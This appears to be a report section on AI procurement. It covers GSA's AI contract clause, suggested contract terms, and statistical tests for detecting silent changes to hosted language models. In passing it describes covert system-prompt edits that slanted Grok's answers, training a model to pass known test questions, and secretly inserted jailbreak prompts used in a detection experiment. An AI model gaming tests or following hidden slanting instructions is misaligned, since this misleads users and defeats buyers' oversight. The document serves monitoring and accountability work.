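Keeping up is harder when the owner releases models quickly. Google released Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash within six weeks in the summer of 2026. A customer that tested all three would have spent about 100 hours reading. One that settled on 3.7 would have lost access to it in October, while 3.6 was still in service. A customer can reasonably skip some releases, but it has to guess which ones will last.

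Customers can test two versions side by side only while both are running, so they have good reason to ask for a guaranteed overlap in the contract. They should also save the old model's answers to a fixed set of questions before it retires. Otherwise, if someone later complains that the chatbot has become stricter, an agency will have nothing to compare its answers with.

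## Contract terms and their enforcement

Published retirement periods are a weak guarantee because the owner can change its policy at any time. A signed contract is harder to change, and the customer can enforce it. However, most customers accept the owner's standard terms online instead of negotiating a contract.

### What the standard terms promise

The standard business terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used in 2025 were much like those for other rented software. The companies kept the right to change their services and mostly supplied them "as is", but OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. A customer might therefore have had a claim if OpenAI had quietly altered a model snapshot that the documentation described as fixed. The warranty probably wouldn't have helped a customer whose chatbot began treating a newspaper as unreliable,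 because documentation doesn't specify how a model treats particular newspapers.

OpenAI and Anthropic also limited most claims to about what the customer had paid them in the previous 12 months. Models are cheap to use, so that may not be much. At Grok 4.7's prices, the hypothetical benefits agency's 20,000 daily queries, each with 1,500 tokens in and 500 out, would cost about $120 a day, or $43,800 a year. If an agent wrongly turned down 267 applicants and reopening each case took $200 of staff time, the agency would spend $53,400 before it compensated anyone, and a cap like this would prevent it from recovering the full amount.

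### Three versions of a government clause

The US government can ask for more, because few sellers want to lose it as a customer. Its most detailed attempt to do so is GSA's purchasing clause 552.239-7001. GSA published a first draft on 6 March 2026 and planned within weeks to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of standing contracts that agencies across the government buy from. The draft would have overridden vendors' terms of service, which Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) describes as a break with GSA's past practice. GSA then postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

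A second draft followed on 17 June and drew more than 75 comments. At the end of September, GSA issued the final text in memo RGO-2026-01 as a "class deviation", which changes the agency's purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

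| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a successor before the old model goes | Reasonable efforts: 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one | Same periods | Same periods, still "reasonable efforts" |
| Notice of a harmful change | Within 7 days of identifying it | Within 7 days | Within 7 days of identifying it |
| Government's own tests | At any time, on the system its staff use | Same right, but the government must share enough to allow a fix | Same right; contractor makes best efforts to supply the tools |
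| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, after termination over "unbiased AI" | Capped at a percentage the contracting officer sets | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Companies covered besides the contractor | Any provider of the AI system | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
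| Neutrality | No favouring "ideological dogmas", such as diversity policies | Stricter duty, without the reference to diversity | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), has the 30-day and 15-day windows, the seven-day notice and the right to test. The final clause keeps all of these core terms, according to Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026). Zava warns that the window is not guaranteed, because a contractor that makes reasonable efforts and fails has still complied.

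GSA's June draft would also have required 30 days' notice before a planned material change, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026). Neither Zava nor Will mentions that duty in describing the final clause. The same draft renamed the "change management" paragraph "Change Notification", according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The new name is more accurate, because the paragraph requires the contractor to tell the government about a harmful change but not to undo it.

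A lesser-known term, which may help more than the notice does, covers systems that work in several steps. The contractor must make available a summary of the recorded steps, including which model handled the request and which sources the system retrieved. An agency could use these records to spot a redirected model or a source that had suddenly disappeared from the answers. The duty covers only what the system already records, so Zava suggests pulling one summary during a trial to see what is missing.

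The clause applies when the government buys an AI product but not when a contractor uses one internally, which leaves a large gap. A consultancy could draft a market study with a slanted model and deliver only the study, and it would not have to give the government any of these notices unless the contracting officer had extended the clause to that tool.

### The clause and a 16-hour failure

Suppose a federal chatbot had depended on the Grok system that failed in July 2025, and its contractor had identified the problem at 9 AM on 8 July, about six hours before xAI switched off the replies. Under the final clause, the contractor would have had until 9 AM on 15 July to tell the government, nearly a week after the last bad reply.

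Breaches have a shorter reporting deadline. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists a duty to report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. However, a faulty update isn't necessarily a violation, because the contractor owes only reasonable efforts at accuracy and could release a faulty update despite making them.

The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects the contractor found. This information would help the agency correct its 267 altered answers, no matter how late the notice came.

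The delay does more damage when a change stays live. At 400 affected queries a day, the agency would give out 2,800 altered answers if the contractor took its full seven days to tell the agency. If the contractor rents the model from someone else, the owner might take seven days to tell the contractor, and the contractor could take another seven to tell the agency, which would raise the total to 5,600 altered answers.

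The seven-day reporting deadline starts when the contractor identifies bias, so a contractor that never looks for bias may never have to report any. The accidental cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time lasted 25 days. If this clause had covered that model and OpenAI had discovered the error on the last day, it could have waited another week to tell the government and still have complied. Requiring contractors to run the agreed tests every week would remove most of this incentive not to look.

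The contractual right that is useful within 16 hours is the right to suspend use of the model, though someone at the agency must first notice the failure. GSA strengthened this right, so the government no longer has to point to a performance problem before it stops using the model. An agency can switch off its own chatbot without anyone's permission, but the contractual right lets it do so without breaching its agreement. The order should also specify whether the agency keeps paying during the suspension.

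### Measuring "materially"

Under the wording Will quotes, the contractor must report a "material change that materially increases" output bias. It must also report a material change that weakens guardrails or makes answers less truthful. Neither "material" nor "materially" has a numerical threshold, and whether a change must be reported depends heavily on what the contractor measures.

In the invented example, 2% of the agency's queries are on the affected topic. If its chatbot normally gets 95% of answers right and a change makes every answer on that topic wrong, accuracy for people asking about it falls from 95% to zero. The overall score falls only 1.9 points, to 93.1%, and a contractor could honestly call that drop immaterial.

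The June draft defined "Material Change". The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents app developers, objected that the standard was absolute. The Business Software Alliance (2026) wanted GSA to revise the notification terms and ask only for commercially reasonable efforts. GovWin IQ had already pointed out that small firms reselling fast-changing commercial models might struggle to supply the notices at all. These complaints are fair, because a reseller of Gemini learns about most changes from Google and may have nobody on staff who could measure a change in bias.

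The parties could solve much of this by agreeing on numerical thresholds for each order. They might choose 20 topics that matter to the agency and treat a rise of more than ten percentage points in wrong answers or refusals on any one topic as material. They would need to set the thresholds carefully because a model's answers vary by chance. Still, even an imperfect threshold gives a small contractor something it can check and the agency evidence to show a judge.

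GSA could also settle the question with its own tests. The March draft allowed it to keep its benchmarks secret. The June draft also allowed undisclosed benchmarks, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), and the law firm PilieroMazza notes that the government would have to share enough information for the contractor to fix a problem. The software industry preferred widely available tests.

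GSA has good reason to keep its test questions secret, since an owner that knows them can train its model to pass without changing the model's other behavior. But a contractor that sees only the score can't contest a failing grade or repair the model. GSA could keep its current questions private and release its retired questions and some failed answers.

More importantly, the final clause lets the government test the system its users actually have, with the owner's prompt, the filters and any retrieved pages in place. A test of the model alone would miss an instruction like the one that produced "white genocide" replies in May 2025.

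### Binding an owner the contractor merely buys from

A contract binds only those who agree to it. If an agency buys a chatbot from an integrator that rents the model from xAI, the agency has no direct claim against xAI for breaking the terms of the agency's contract. Lawyers deal with this through flow-down clauses, which require the main contractor to impose the same terms on its suppliers. These clauses work well when the contractor is a large customer of a small supplier. Here, the supplier is often one of the most valuable companies in the world, and the contractor has accepted the supplier's terms online without negotiating.

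GSA's March draft made the contractor responsible for its provider's compliance. Contractors might have had to renegotiate their agreements with AI companies, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The June version still covered developers, operators and integrators that might not be party to the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026).

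Industry objected to GSA's proposed clause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents firms that sell to the government, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that integrators can't guarantee a model's neutrality or bind commercial providers. The contractors' association PSC (2026) said that passing the clause's requirements down to developers of open-weight models would be unworkable, and asked for a phased start. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause.

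GSA conceded much of this. The final clause flows down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the contractor must make "best efforts" to vet them. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia, whom Will quotes, had argued for this approach on the principle that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

That principle is sensible for protecting data, the clause's main purpose, but it works poorly for value changes because a model's values come from whoever trains and instructs it. Some cloud hosts run a model without giving its owner access to customers' data, so the owner might not count as a subcontractor even though it trains every new version the agency uses. The exemption does much less harm when the contractor has downloaded an open-weight model, because the developer can't alter that copy.

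GSA also made a concession about retirements. When an outside provider retires a model, the contractor has five business days to pass on the provider's notice and must make best efforts to offer the successor once it is available. Zava applies this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic gave customers 61 days to stop using. A contractor that used all five business days would have left the agency 54 days. With Google's 14 days' notice for Gemini 4 Argon, the agency would have had seven days, too few for the 30-day comparison the clause envisages.

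The final clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including click-through terms. This helps the government when the conflicting terms are the contractor's, or when they are the model owner's and the owner sells directly to the government. The clause can't bind an owner that has signed nothing.

An agency's two realistic choices are therefore to buy from the owner, as GSA did with its 42-cent Grok deal, or to make the integrator pay when the owner changes the model. An integrator that accepts this risk will charge for it, and a small one might go bankrupt just when the agency needs the money.

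The price of the model limits the remedy in either case. GSA's 25% cap applies to the cost of taking a system out of service after the agency terminates an order for cause. If the clause covered one agency's 42-cent order for Grok, the cap would be about ten cents.

### Whose neutrality

Under the March draft, a contractor could not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs. The February 2025 instruction that shielded Musk and Trump from critical sources would have clearly breached this term. The contractor also had to document known biases on request, including political and commercial ones. In June, GSA made the neutrality duty stricter and, according to Pullin and colleagues, named system prompts and fine-tuning. On this reading, the "unbiased AI" terms were the best protection an agency had.

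The same terms let the buyer impose its own views. The March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogmas", and it required contractors, when asked, to carry out new White House budget office directives on AI "to the maximum extent possible". An administration could therefore have redefined acceptable answers mid-contract. The draft also barred the model from refusing work because of its provider's "discretionary policies". *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, from the law firm Burr & Forman, linked that term to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

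This power had practical limits. The draft did not require anyone to retrain a model, and the law firm Jones Walker observes that most commercial models have built-in guardrails that no contract can override. But a contractor could satisfy many demands by editing a prompt.

GSA dropped most of this language in the final clause. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the change. She considers the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the new duty to make reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity leaves less room for political pressure, though officials could still interpret it too broadly.

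The government still reserves the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what that phrase means, and a contractor wouldn't either. America.gov's original answer about the 2020 election was accurate and contradicted the president. An official who disliked that answer could call it ideological and suspend the model, and the contractor would have little basis for objecting.

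GSA's retreat also made it harder for agencies to challenge hidden instructions like February's, a drawback that its critics have mostly not discussed. Without the ban on partisan judgments, an agency that found such an instruction would have to argue that hiding critical sources isn't a reasonable effort at objectivity. It would probably win, but the March wording would have made the case much simpler. President Trump's order on "woke AI" still has a similar ban.

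A narrower term could protect the buyer without defining neutrality. It would require the owner to disclose any instruction that favours or disfavours a named person, company, party or news source, and require the buyer to put its own requests for such instructions in writing. This would cover both the February instruction and an official's demand for a friendlier answer. It wouldn't catch a slant that comes from training, so the buyer would still need to test the model.

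### What private buyers can obtain

A firm that spends a few thousand dollars a year on a model cannot negotiate GSA's clause with Google. It usually has more influence over the integrator that sells it the finished service, and should concentrate on terms that cost the seller little, such as the right to leave without a penalty after a harmful change. An honest seller expects customers to use this right rarely, and a customer that can leave at once depends much less on proving damages later.

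Zava recommends copying the structure of GSA's clause at the next renewal. The buyer should ask when the evaluation window starts and how its software can reach the new model while the old one still works. It should also ask the integrator to show the owner's retirement notice alongside the integrator's migration plan. The buyer needs test questions to make use of the window, and it should keep a copy of them outside the owner's testing tool, because the tool may be retired too. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of its Evals tool for 30 November 2026, the same day that Anthropic was due to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5.

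A small buyer can also attach dated copies of the owner's public promises to its contract with the integrator. If the owner has promised on its website that a dated model "will not be updated", as xAI did, the integrator can agree to treat a change as grounds for a refund. The buyer can then hold the integrator to that agreement even if the owner later edits the web page.

Banks have stronger arguments because their supervisors expect them to control their suppliers. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the statistical models banks use to price loans and measure risk. A bank that bought a model was expected to obtain the vendor's evidence of testing, validate its own use of the product, keep checking the results, and have a plan in case the vendor stopped supporting the model. The guidance is older than large language models, but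 these steps suit them well.

In 2023 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation added guidance on suppliers in general. They advised banks to consider contract terms on audits, notice of significant changes, subcontractors and termination. Such guidance doesn't have the force of law, but a bank that ignores it can expect difficult questions at its next examination.

The European Union has gone further by dictating parts of the contracts that banks, insurers and other financial firms sign with technology suppliers. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, contracts for critical or important functions must give the firm the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and an adequate transition period if the firm leaves. They must also require the supplier to report developments that might materially affect its ability to deliver the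 service at the agreed level.

That last duty can miss a change in the model's behaviour, because service levels normally measure things like availability and speed. A model that has started to treat applicants from one district more harshly can still answer quickly and stay online 99.9% of the time, so its owner would have nothing to report. A bank can cover such changes by adding a measure of behaviour to the service levels, such as the difference between the model's recommendations for applicants who differ only in their address. It needs such a measure anyway, because a lender remains responsible for discriminatory lending even when a supplier's model caused it.

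The large cloud hosts have published contract addenda for customers covered by the European act. Firms outside finance can ask for similar terms. The host may refuse, but it has already written the text.

### A set of terms to copy

The terms below are adapted from GSA's clause and from banking practice. The deadlines and percentages are suggestions, and a buyer should adjust them according to how much harm an altered answer could cause.

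| Term | How the buyer tests it | Remedy if the seller fails |
|---|---|---|
| The seller keeps the weights and its own added instructions fixed behind a named version | Ask the same questions every day; check the model name in each reply | Seller restores the old version within a day, or the buyer leaves without a penalty |
| Both old and new models stay available for 30 days | Send requests to both on the first day | The old model stays on until the buyer has had 30 days |
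| The seller warns the buyer within four hours of finding a harmful change, and explains it within 72 hours | Hold a yearly drill; compare notices with the owner's public statements | A fixed credit for each late day |
| Errors or refusals on any agreed topic rise by no more than ten points | Run the buyer's own questions on the live service | Buyer suspends use and payment; after ten working days without a repair, it may terminate |
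| The seller discloses instructions about named people, companies, parties or news sources | Inspect the full prompt under a confidentiality agreement | Seller removes the instruction and pays for a review of affected answers |
| The seller records the model, prompt version and sources behind each answer | Pull ten records during the trial and ten each month | Buyer withholds part of the month's fee |
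| An integrator forwards the owner's notices by the next working day | Compare them with the owner's retirement page | Integrator pays for the emergency move |

Few sellers will accept every term in the table. For example, an integrator can't promise that Anthropic will keep a model's weights fixed, but it can promise a refund if they change. Sellers will resist prompt inspection the most. A reasonable fallback is to have an independent reviewer read the prompt and report only whether it contains the kind of instructions the term covers.

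Credits and refunds should be fixed amounts. A buyer that has to prove its losses from an altered answer will usually give up, especially when the standard cap limits the claim to a year's fees. For the benefits agency, a credit of $2,000 a day would be nearly 17 times its daily bill for the model, enough for a seller to notice. A small buyer that can get only two of these terms should probably take the 30-day overlap and the right to suspend and leave. It can use both without winning an argument about what "materially" means, provided it has an alternative to switch to.

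## Detecting that a model has changed

A buyer can't use its right to leave after a harmful change unless it notices the change. It can ask the model the same question every day and compare the answers, but a different answer doesn't prove that the model has changed, because answers also vary by chance. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation by making the model choose the most likely token every time. But the tokens' scores still vary slightly with the load on the server, which can change the answer when two tokens are almost tied.

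The customer therefore has to compare two sets of answers. Let *P* be the distribution of the model's answers when the customer collected its baseline, and *Q* the distribution now. A two-sample test starts from the assumption that nothing has changed, and drops it only if the two sets differ by more than chance would explain:

$$H_0: P = Q \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: P \neq Q$$

A test can raise a false alarm when the model is the same, or it can miss a real change. With a fixed number of requests, a customer can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

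Researchers often sum up a test's accuracy with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a changed model scores higher on the test than an unchanged one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high AUC can overstate how well a test works in daily use. If the scores of changed and unchanged models follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.9 catches only about 30% of changes per run when the customer limits false alarms to 1% of runs on an unchanged model.

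### Log-probability tracking

The cheapest method, which Chauvin and colleagues published in December 2025, ignores the word the model picks and looks at the probabilities behind it. Some APIs return these for the likeliest next tokens, as logarithms. The customer sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the 5 to 20 log-probabilities that come back. It does this several times, averages the values for each token, and compares the averages with those from an earlier period:

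$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of different tokens seen, and the two *a* terms are token *i*'s average log-probabilities in the earlier and later samples.

Suppose only two tokens appear. The first's average moves from −1.20 to −1.35 and the second's from −2.10 to −2.05, so *S* is (0.15 + 0.05)/2 = 0.10. To test whether chance could explain this, the customer pools all the replies, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates *S*, repeating this 1,000 times. If 12 of the random splits give 0.10 or more, the p-value is 0.012, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 1.2% of the time.

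The team built a benchmark called TinyChange to find out how small a change the method can catch. It consists of 58 altered copies of an open-weight model. Some copies get between 1 and 512 steps of further training, with one real conversation between a user and GPT-4 per step. Others have a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added to their weights. The team altered five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights this way, which gave 290 copies, and ran 1,000 tests on each copy, using ten replies from the original model and ten from the copy in each test. It mixed the test requests with other people's questions to imitate a busy server.

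Log-probability tracking had an average AUC of 0.915. An older method, which gives the model 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a well-known exam for language models, had an AUC of 0.878. Another older method, model equality testing (MET), compares samples of longer answers and had an AUC of 0.670. The margins of error for the first two overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, but it is much cheaper. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly sampling costs $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $146 with MET and $332 with the algebra questions.

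The 14 cents a year buys only one request an hour, so collecting ten replies takes ten hours. Collecting ten replies every hour would still cost only about $1.42 a year.

The method can detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, which here means training on one conversation. All three methods had much more difficulty detecting LoRA, a cheaper technique that trains a small set of added weights. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

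One step of training on an everyday conversation is very unlikely to change how a model treats a newspaper. Real retraining takes many more steps, so the test is more than sensitive enough to detect it, but the test can also pick up changes no user would notice.

The team then sent its one-letter request every hour to 189 endpoints (each is one model served by one provider) for more than four months in 2025. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected more stability because the weights are public. It found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One was on xAI's Grok 4, between July and October 2025, and may have been the model fix that xAI had promised in July, a move to different servers, or something else.

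The team has not confirmed what happened in any of these cases. When it asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. Nebius did say that it makes changes regularly.

The team used a far stricter alarm rule for this monitoring than for its benchmark. It compared the latest 24 hourly replies with the 24 before them, and counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. It needed a strict rule because testing 189 endpoints every hour at a 1% error rate would produce about 45 false alarms a day. But the monitoring probably missed many changes as small as those in TinyChange. It was also slow, and a fault as short as xAI's 16-hour failure would fill only two-thirds of a 24-hour window, while a three-hour fault would fill an eighth.

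The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, 164 (23%) returned them, including all of xAI's models available at the time. Providers can also make the method more expensive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. At one request an hour, the requirement raises the yearly cost from $0.14 to about $1.72.

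### Border inputs

In February 2026, Chauvin and colleagues published a second method, B3IT, which needs only the text of the reply. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which two next tokens are nearly tied. Suppose two tokens are far ahead of the rest and their scores differ by *g*. At temperature *T*, the model picks the first one with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

If the two tokens' scores are exactly tied, the first token's probability is 50% at any temperature. Suppose a tiny update raises its score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises to 50.25%, and a customer would need hundreds of thousands of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a customer would need only a handful. If the first token had started with a lead of 1, the customer couldn't detect the update at the low temperature, because the model would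 pick that token every time both before and after.

Exact ties should almost never happen in theory. In practice they are common, probably because computers round the scores and because the scores wobble. The customer finds and uses them like this:

1. Send very short prompts at temperature zero, three times each.
2. Keep the first five prompts that get more than one answer.
3. Send each of those 50 times and save the answers as a baseline.
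4. At every later check, send each one three times and compare the answers with the baseline.

The simplest rule for step 4 is to raise an alarm whenever a token appears in one set of answers but not in the other. For a prompt with *k* tied tokens, *a* baseline answers and *b* new ones, the chance of a false alarm is at most

$$k\left[\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{a} + \left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{b}\right]$$

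With two tied tokens, 50 baseline answers and three new ones, the chance of a false alarm on one prompt is 25%, because three tosses of a fair coin all match a quarter of the time. With five prompts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 76%, which is too high for the test to be useful.

In its experiments, the team instead measured the distance between the two sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the five prompts. If a tie collapses to a single token, the distance is 0.5. An unchanged model would average that much by chance only if it gave the same answer all three times to each of the five prompts, which should happen about once in 1,000 checks.

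On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT achieved an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Its AUC was still 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. The best other method that needed only text, a version of MET run at temperature zero, achieved 0.61 at a similar cost and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year.

The team found at least one border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and on 78% after a longer search. It chose these endpoints partly for their low prices, so the figures may not hold for the most capable models. xAI's small Grok 3 mini yielded four border inputs in 6,000 requests. An earlier search found none in about 5,000 prompts to a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

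Two trends are making B3IT harder to use. When a model reasons before answering and the provider hides the reasoning, the customer never sees the first token, so B3IT can't test the model cheaply. B3IT also needs a temperature near zero, but Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its October 2026 API version.

The team checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One has an explanation in the changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which recorded on 29 January 2026 that it had redirected a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights. This is the only provider-documented change that either of the team's methods has caught on a live API. The team counted a change only if the answers stayed different for at least four days, so it would have missed a 16-hour failure.

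### Comparing an API with a trusted copy

Both of these methods compare a model with its own past, so they won't detect a change the provider made before the customer collected its baseline. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the API with a copy of the model that the customer runs itself. The method works only for open-weight models, so an agency that rents Claude or Gemini can't use it. It is useful for checking whether a host is really serving the open-weight model that an agency rents from it.

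The customer takes 100 ordinary questions. It sends each one to the API once and to its own copy 100 times. It then scores every answer by how far down the copy's list of likely tokens each of the answer's tokens was, taking the logarithm of each position and averaging. The next step is to find where the API's score falls among the copy's *m* scores for the same question:

$$r = \frac{B + U \times E}{m}$$

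*B* is how many of the copy's scores are below the API's, *E* is how many are equal to it, and *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API is serving the same model, its answers are just as likely to rank high as low, so about ten of the 100 ranks should fall in each tenth of the scale. The Cramér–von Mises statistic, *W*, measures how far the *n* ranks, sorted from lowest to highest, stray from that even spread:

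$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - \frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

A dishonest host might serve the altered model for only some requests. The team measured how often the test raised an alarm as the share of requests served by the altered model rose from none to all, then averaged the results. Because the test allows a 5% false alarm rate, a method that cannot tell the two models apart should average about 0.05.

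The averages were 0.39 to 0.64 for versions of three models rounded to 4 bits per weight and 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit versions, so the test largely missed the milder rounding. It did best against hidden system prompts. The averages were 0.86 to 0.90 when the team secretly gave two models three well-known jailbreak prompts, which tell a model to drop its restrictions.

On live APIs, the test raised an alarm in 96% of runs on a small Llama model served by Nebius and 99% on the same model served by Novita. It did so in 31% of runs on a Gemma model served by Nebius and 19% on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face. When the team moved the models to a different chip in its own laboratory, the test raised an alarm in only 6% to 9% of runs, so a hardware change alone doesn't explain the Llama results. MET raised an alarm in every run on the Mistral model, but only because the service dropped a space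 at the start of each answer.

One test needs 100 API calls, which cost very little, and 10,000 answers from the local copy, which require a suitable processor.

### A second model behind some of the answers

A provider might send a tenth of its customers' requests to a cheaper model and the rest to the advertised one. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test for this. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, but from the API it needs only the text of the answers.

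Detecting a change is harder because even honest providers choose different temperatures, add penalties for repetition and insert default system prompts, all of which shift the answers and usually go undocumented. The method assumes that such settings shift the whole batch of answers a little, whereas a second model produces individual answers that look very odd.

The customer collects 200 answers and uses its own copy of the model to score how surprising each one is:

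$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

The surprise *s* of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the copy assigns to it. *H* is the average of *s* at that point, weighted by the copy's probabilities, and σ² is the variance of *s*. A typical answer has a *z* near zero.

The customer then picks the temperature *T* at which the 200 scores add up closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of honest settings. It counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than the advertised model produces under any of 16 to 19 honest configurations, allowing a 5% false alarm rate for each. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was seven out of 200.

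The team tested 26 endpoints it considered honest based on their documentation and a short check of their settings. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The team then mixed in answers from six other models. When these made up 10% of the answers, the test detected them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and setting.

Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, was the hardest model to detect. With short answers, the detection rate was 33% with 200 requests and 62% with 400. With longer answers from the developer's own platform, it was never above 7%. This is a bad sign for detecting updates, because an owner testing a new version on part of its traffic is usually replacing the old model with a close relative.

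Under the same conditions, the rank-based test and MET detected none of the 10% mixtures. This doesn't contradict the results from Zhu and colleagues, who compared each API with one reference set-up and averaged over all shares of altered traffic. Passing every honest configuration requires a higher threshold, and at that threshold these two tests can't detect a small share of altered traffic.

An audit costs at most $0.16 in API charges and two to eight minutes on one processor.

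| Method | What the customer needs | Result in controlled tests | Cost | Tested on system prompt edits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities from the API | AUC 0.915 on TinyChange | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | No |
| B3IT | Text; temperature near zero; a visible first token | AUC 0.9 on an extended TinyChange | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | No |
| Rank-based test | Text; the model's weights | Average detection of 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden jailbreak prompts | 100 API calls and 10,000 local answers per test | Yes, three jailbreak prompts |
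| API-TAIL | Text; the model's weights | At least 69% detection in 13 of 16 cases, at a 10% share | Up to $0.16 and eight processor-minutes per audit | Two live endpoints only |

### Edits to the system prompt

Chauvin and colleagues cite the edits to Grok's prompt as a reason to build a detector, but TinyChange contains no prompt edits. Both of their methods would probably catch many of them. The owner's prompt is part of the input to every request, so a new sentence should shift the scores for the token after "x" and break near-ties. But nobody has measured how often this happens or how long the sentence has to be. A customer could test this for a few cents by adding a sentence to its own system prompt and checking whether the detector flags the change.

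The jailbreak prompts in the rank-based test are easy to detect because they affect answers on almost every subject. An instruction about one topic is much harder to detect. If 2% of ordinary questions touch on that topic, a test with 100 questions will include about two of them, and two unusual ranks barely change an otherwise even distribution.

Customers can't rely on API-TAIL's test either to catch an edit to the system prompt or to ignore one. Mei and colleagues count a default system prompt as an honest setting, so the test shouldn't raise an alarm when a provider adds one. But on a Qwen endpoint whose provider says it adds its own prompt, the test raised an alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. On a Gemma endpoint with an added prompt, the figures were 0.4% and 53%, though that endpoint also used heavily rounded weights and ignored the temperature setting.

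### Seven false alarms a month

Suppose the benefits agency runs a test every hour and accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm each time. In 30 days it runs 720 tests, so it should expect

$$720 \times 0.01 = 7.2$$

false alarms even if the model never changes. The chance of getting through the month without one is less than 0.1%. After a few weeks of this, staff will probably stop looking.

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is a confirmation test. After an alarm, the software immediately collects new answers and tests again, and it alerts staff only if both tests detect a change. If the two tests are independent, false alarms fall to 7.2 × 0.01 = 0.072 a month, or about one every 14 months. This requires about seven extra tests a month. The agency will miss slightly more real changes at first. If one test catches 90% of them, two in a row catch 81%. But the software checks again every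 hour, so the probability of missing a lasting change three hours in a row is only 0.7%.

The two tests won't be fully independent, because both compare the new answers with the same baseline. If that baseline was unusual, both will give the same wrong result. Collecting a second baseline on another day deals with this. An overloaded server could also affect both tests, which is a reason to wait a few minutes before the second, or to run a third later in the day.

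Another approach is to combine evidence over time. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with a baseline. It converts the resulting p-values into e-values, which average no more than 1 if nothing has changed, and combines them. One standard conversion, 1/(2√p), turns a p-value of 0.01 into 5 and a more ordinary 0.5 into 0.71. Suppose the e-values are multiplied together, starting from 1, and an alarm sounds when the product passes 100. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row would then set it off, while an ordinary result would lower the product. In the ideal case, the chance of a false alarm at this threshold is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues.

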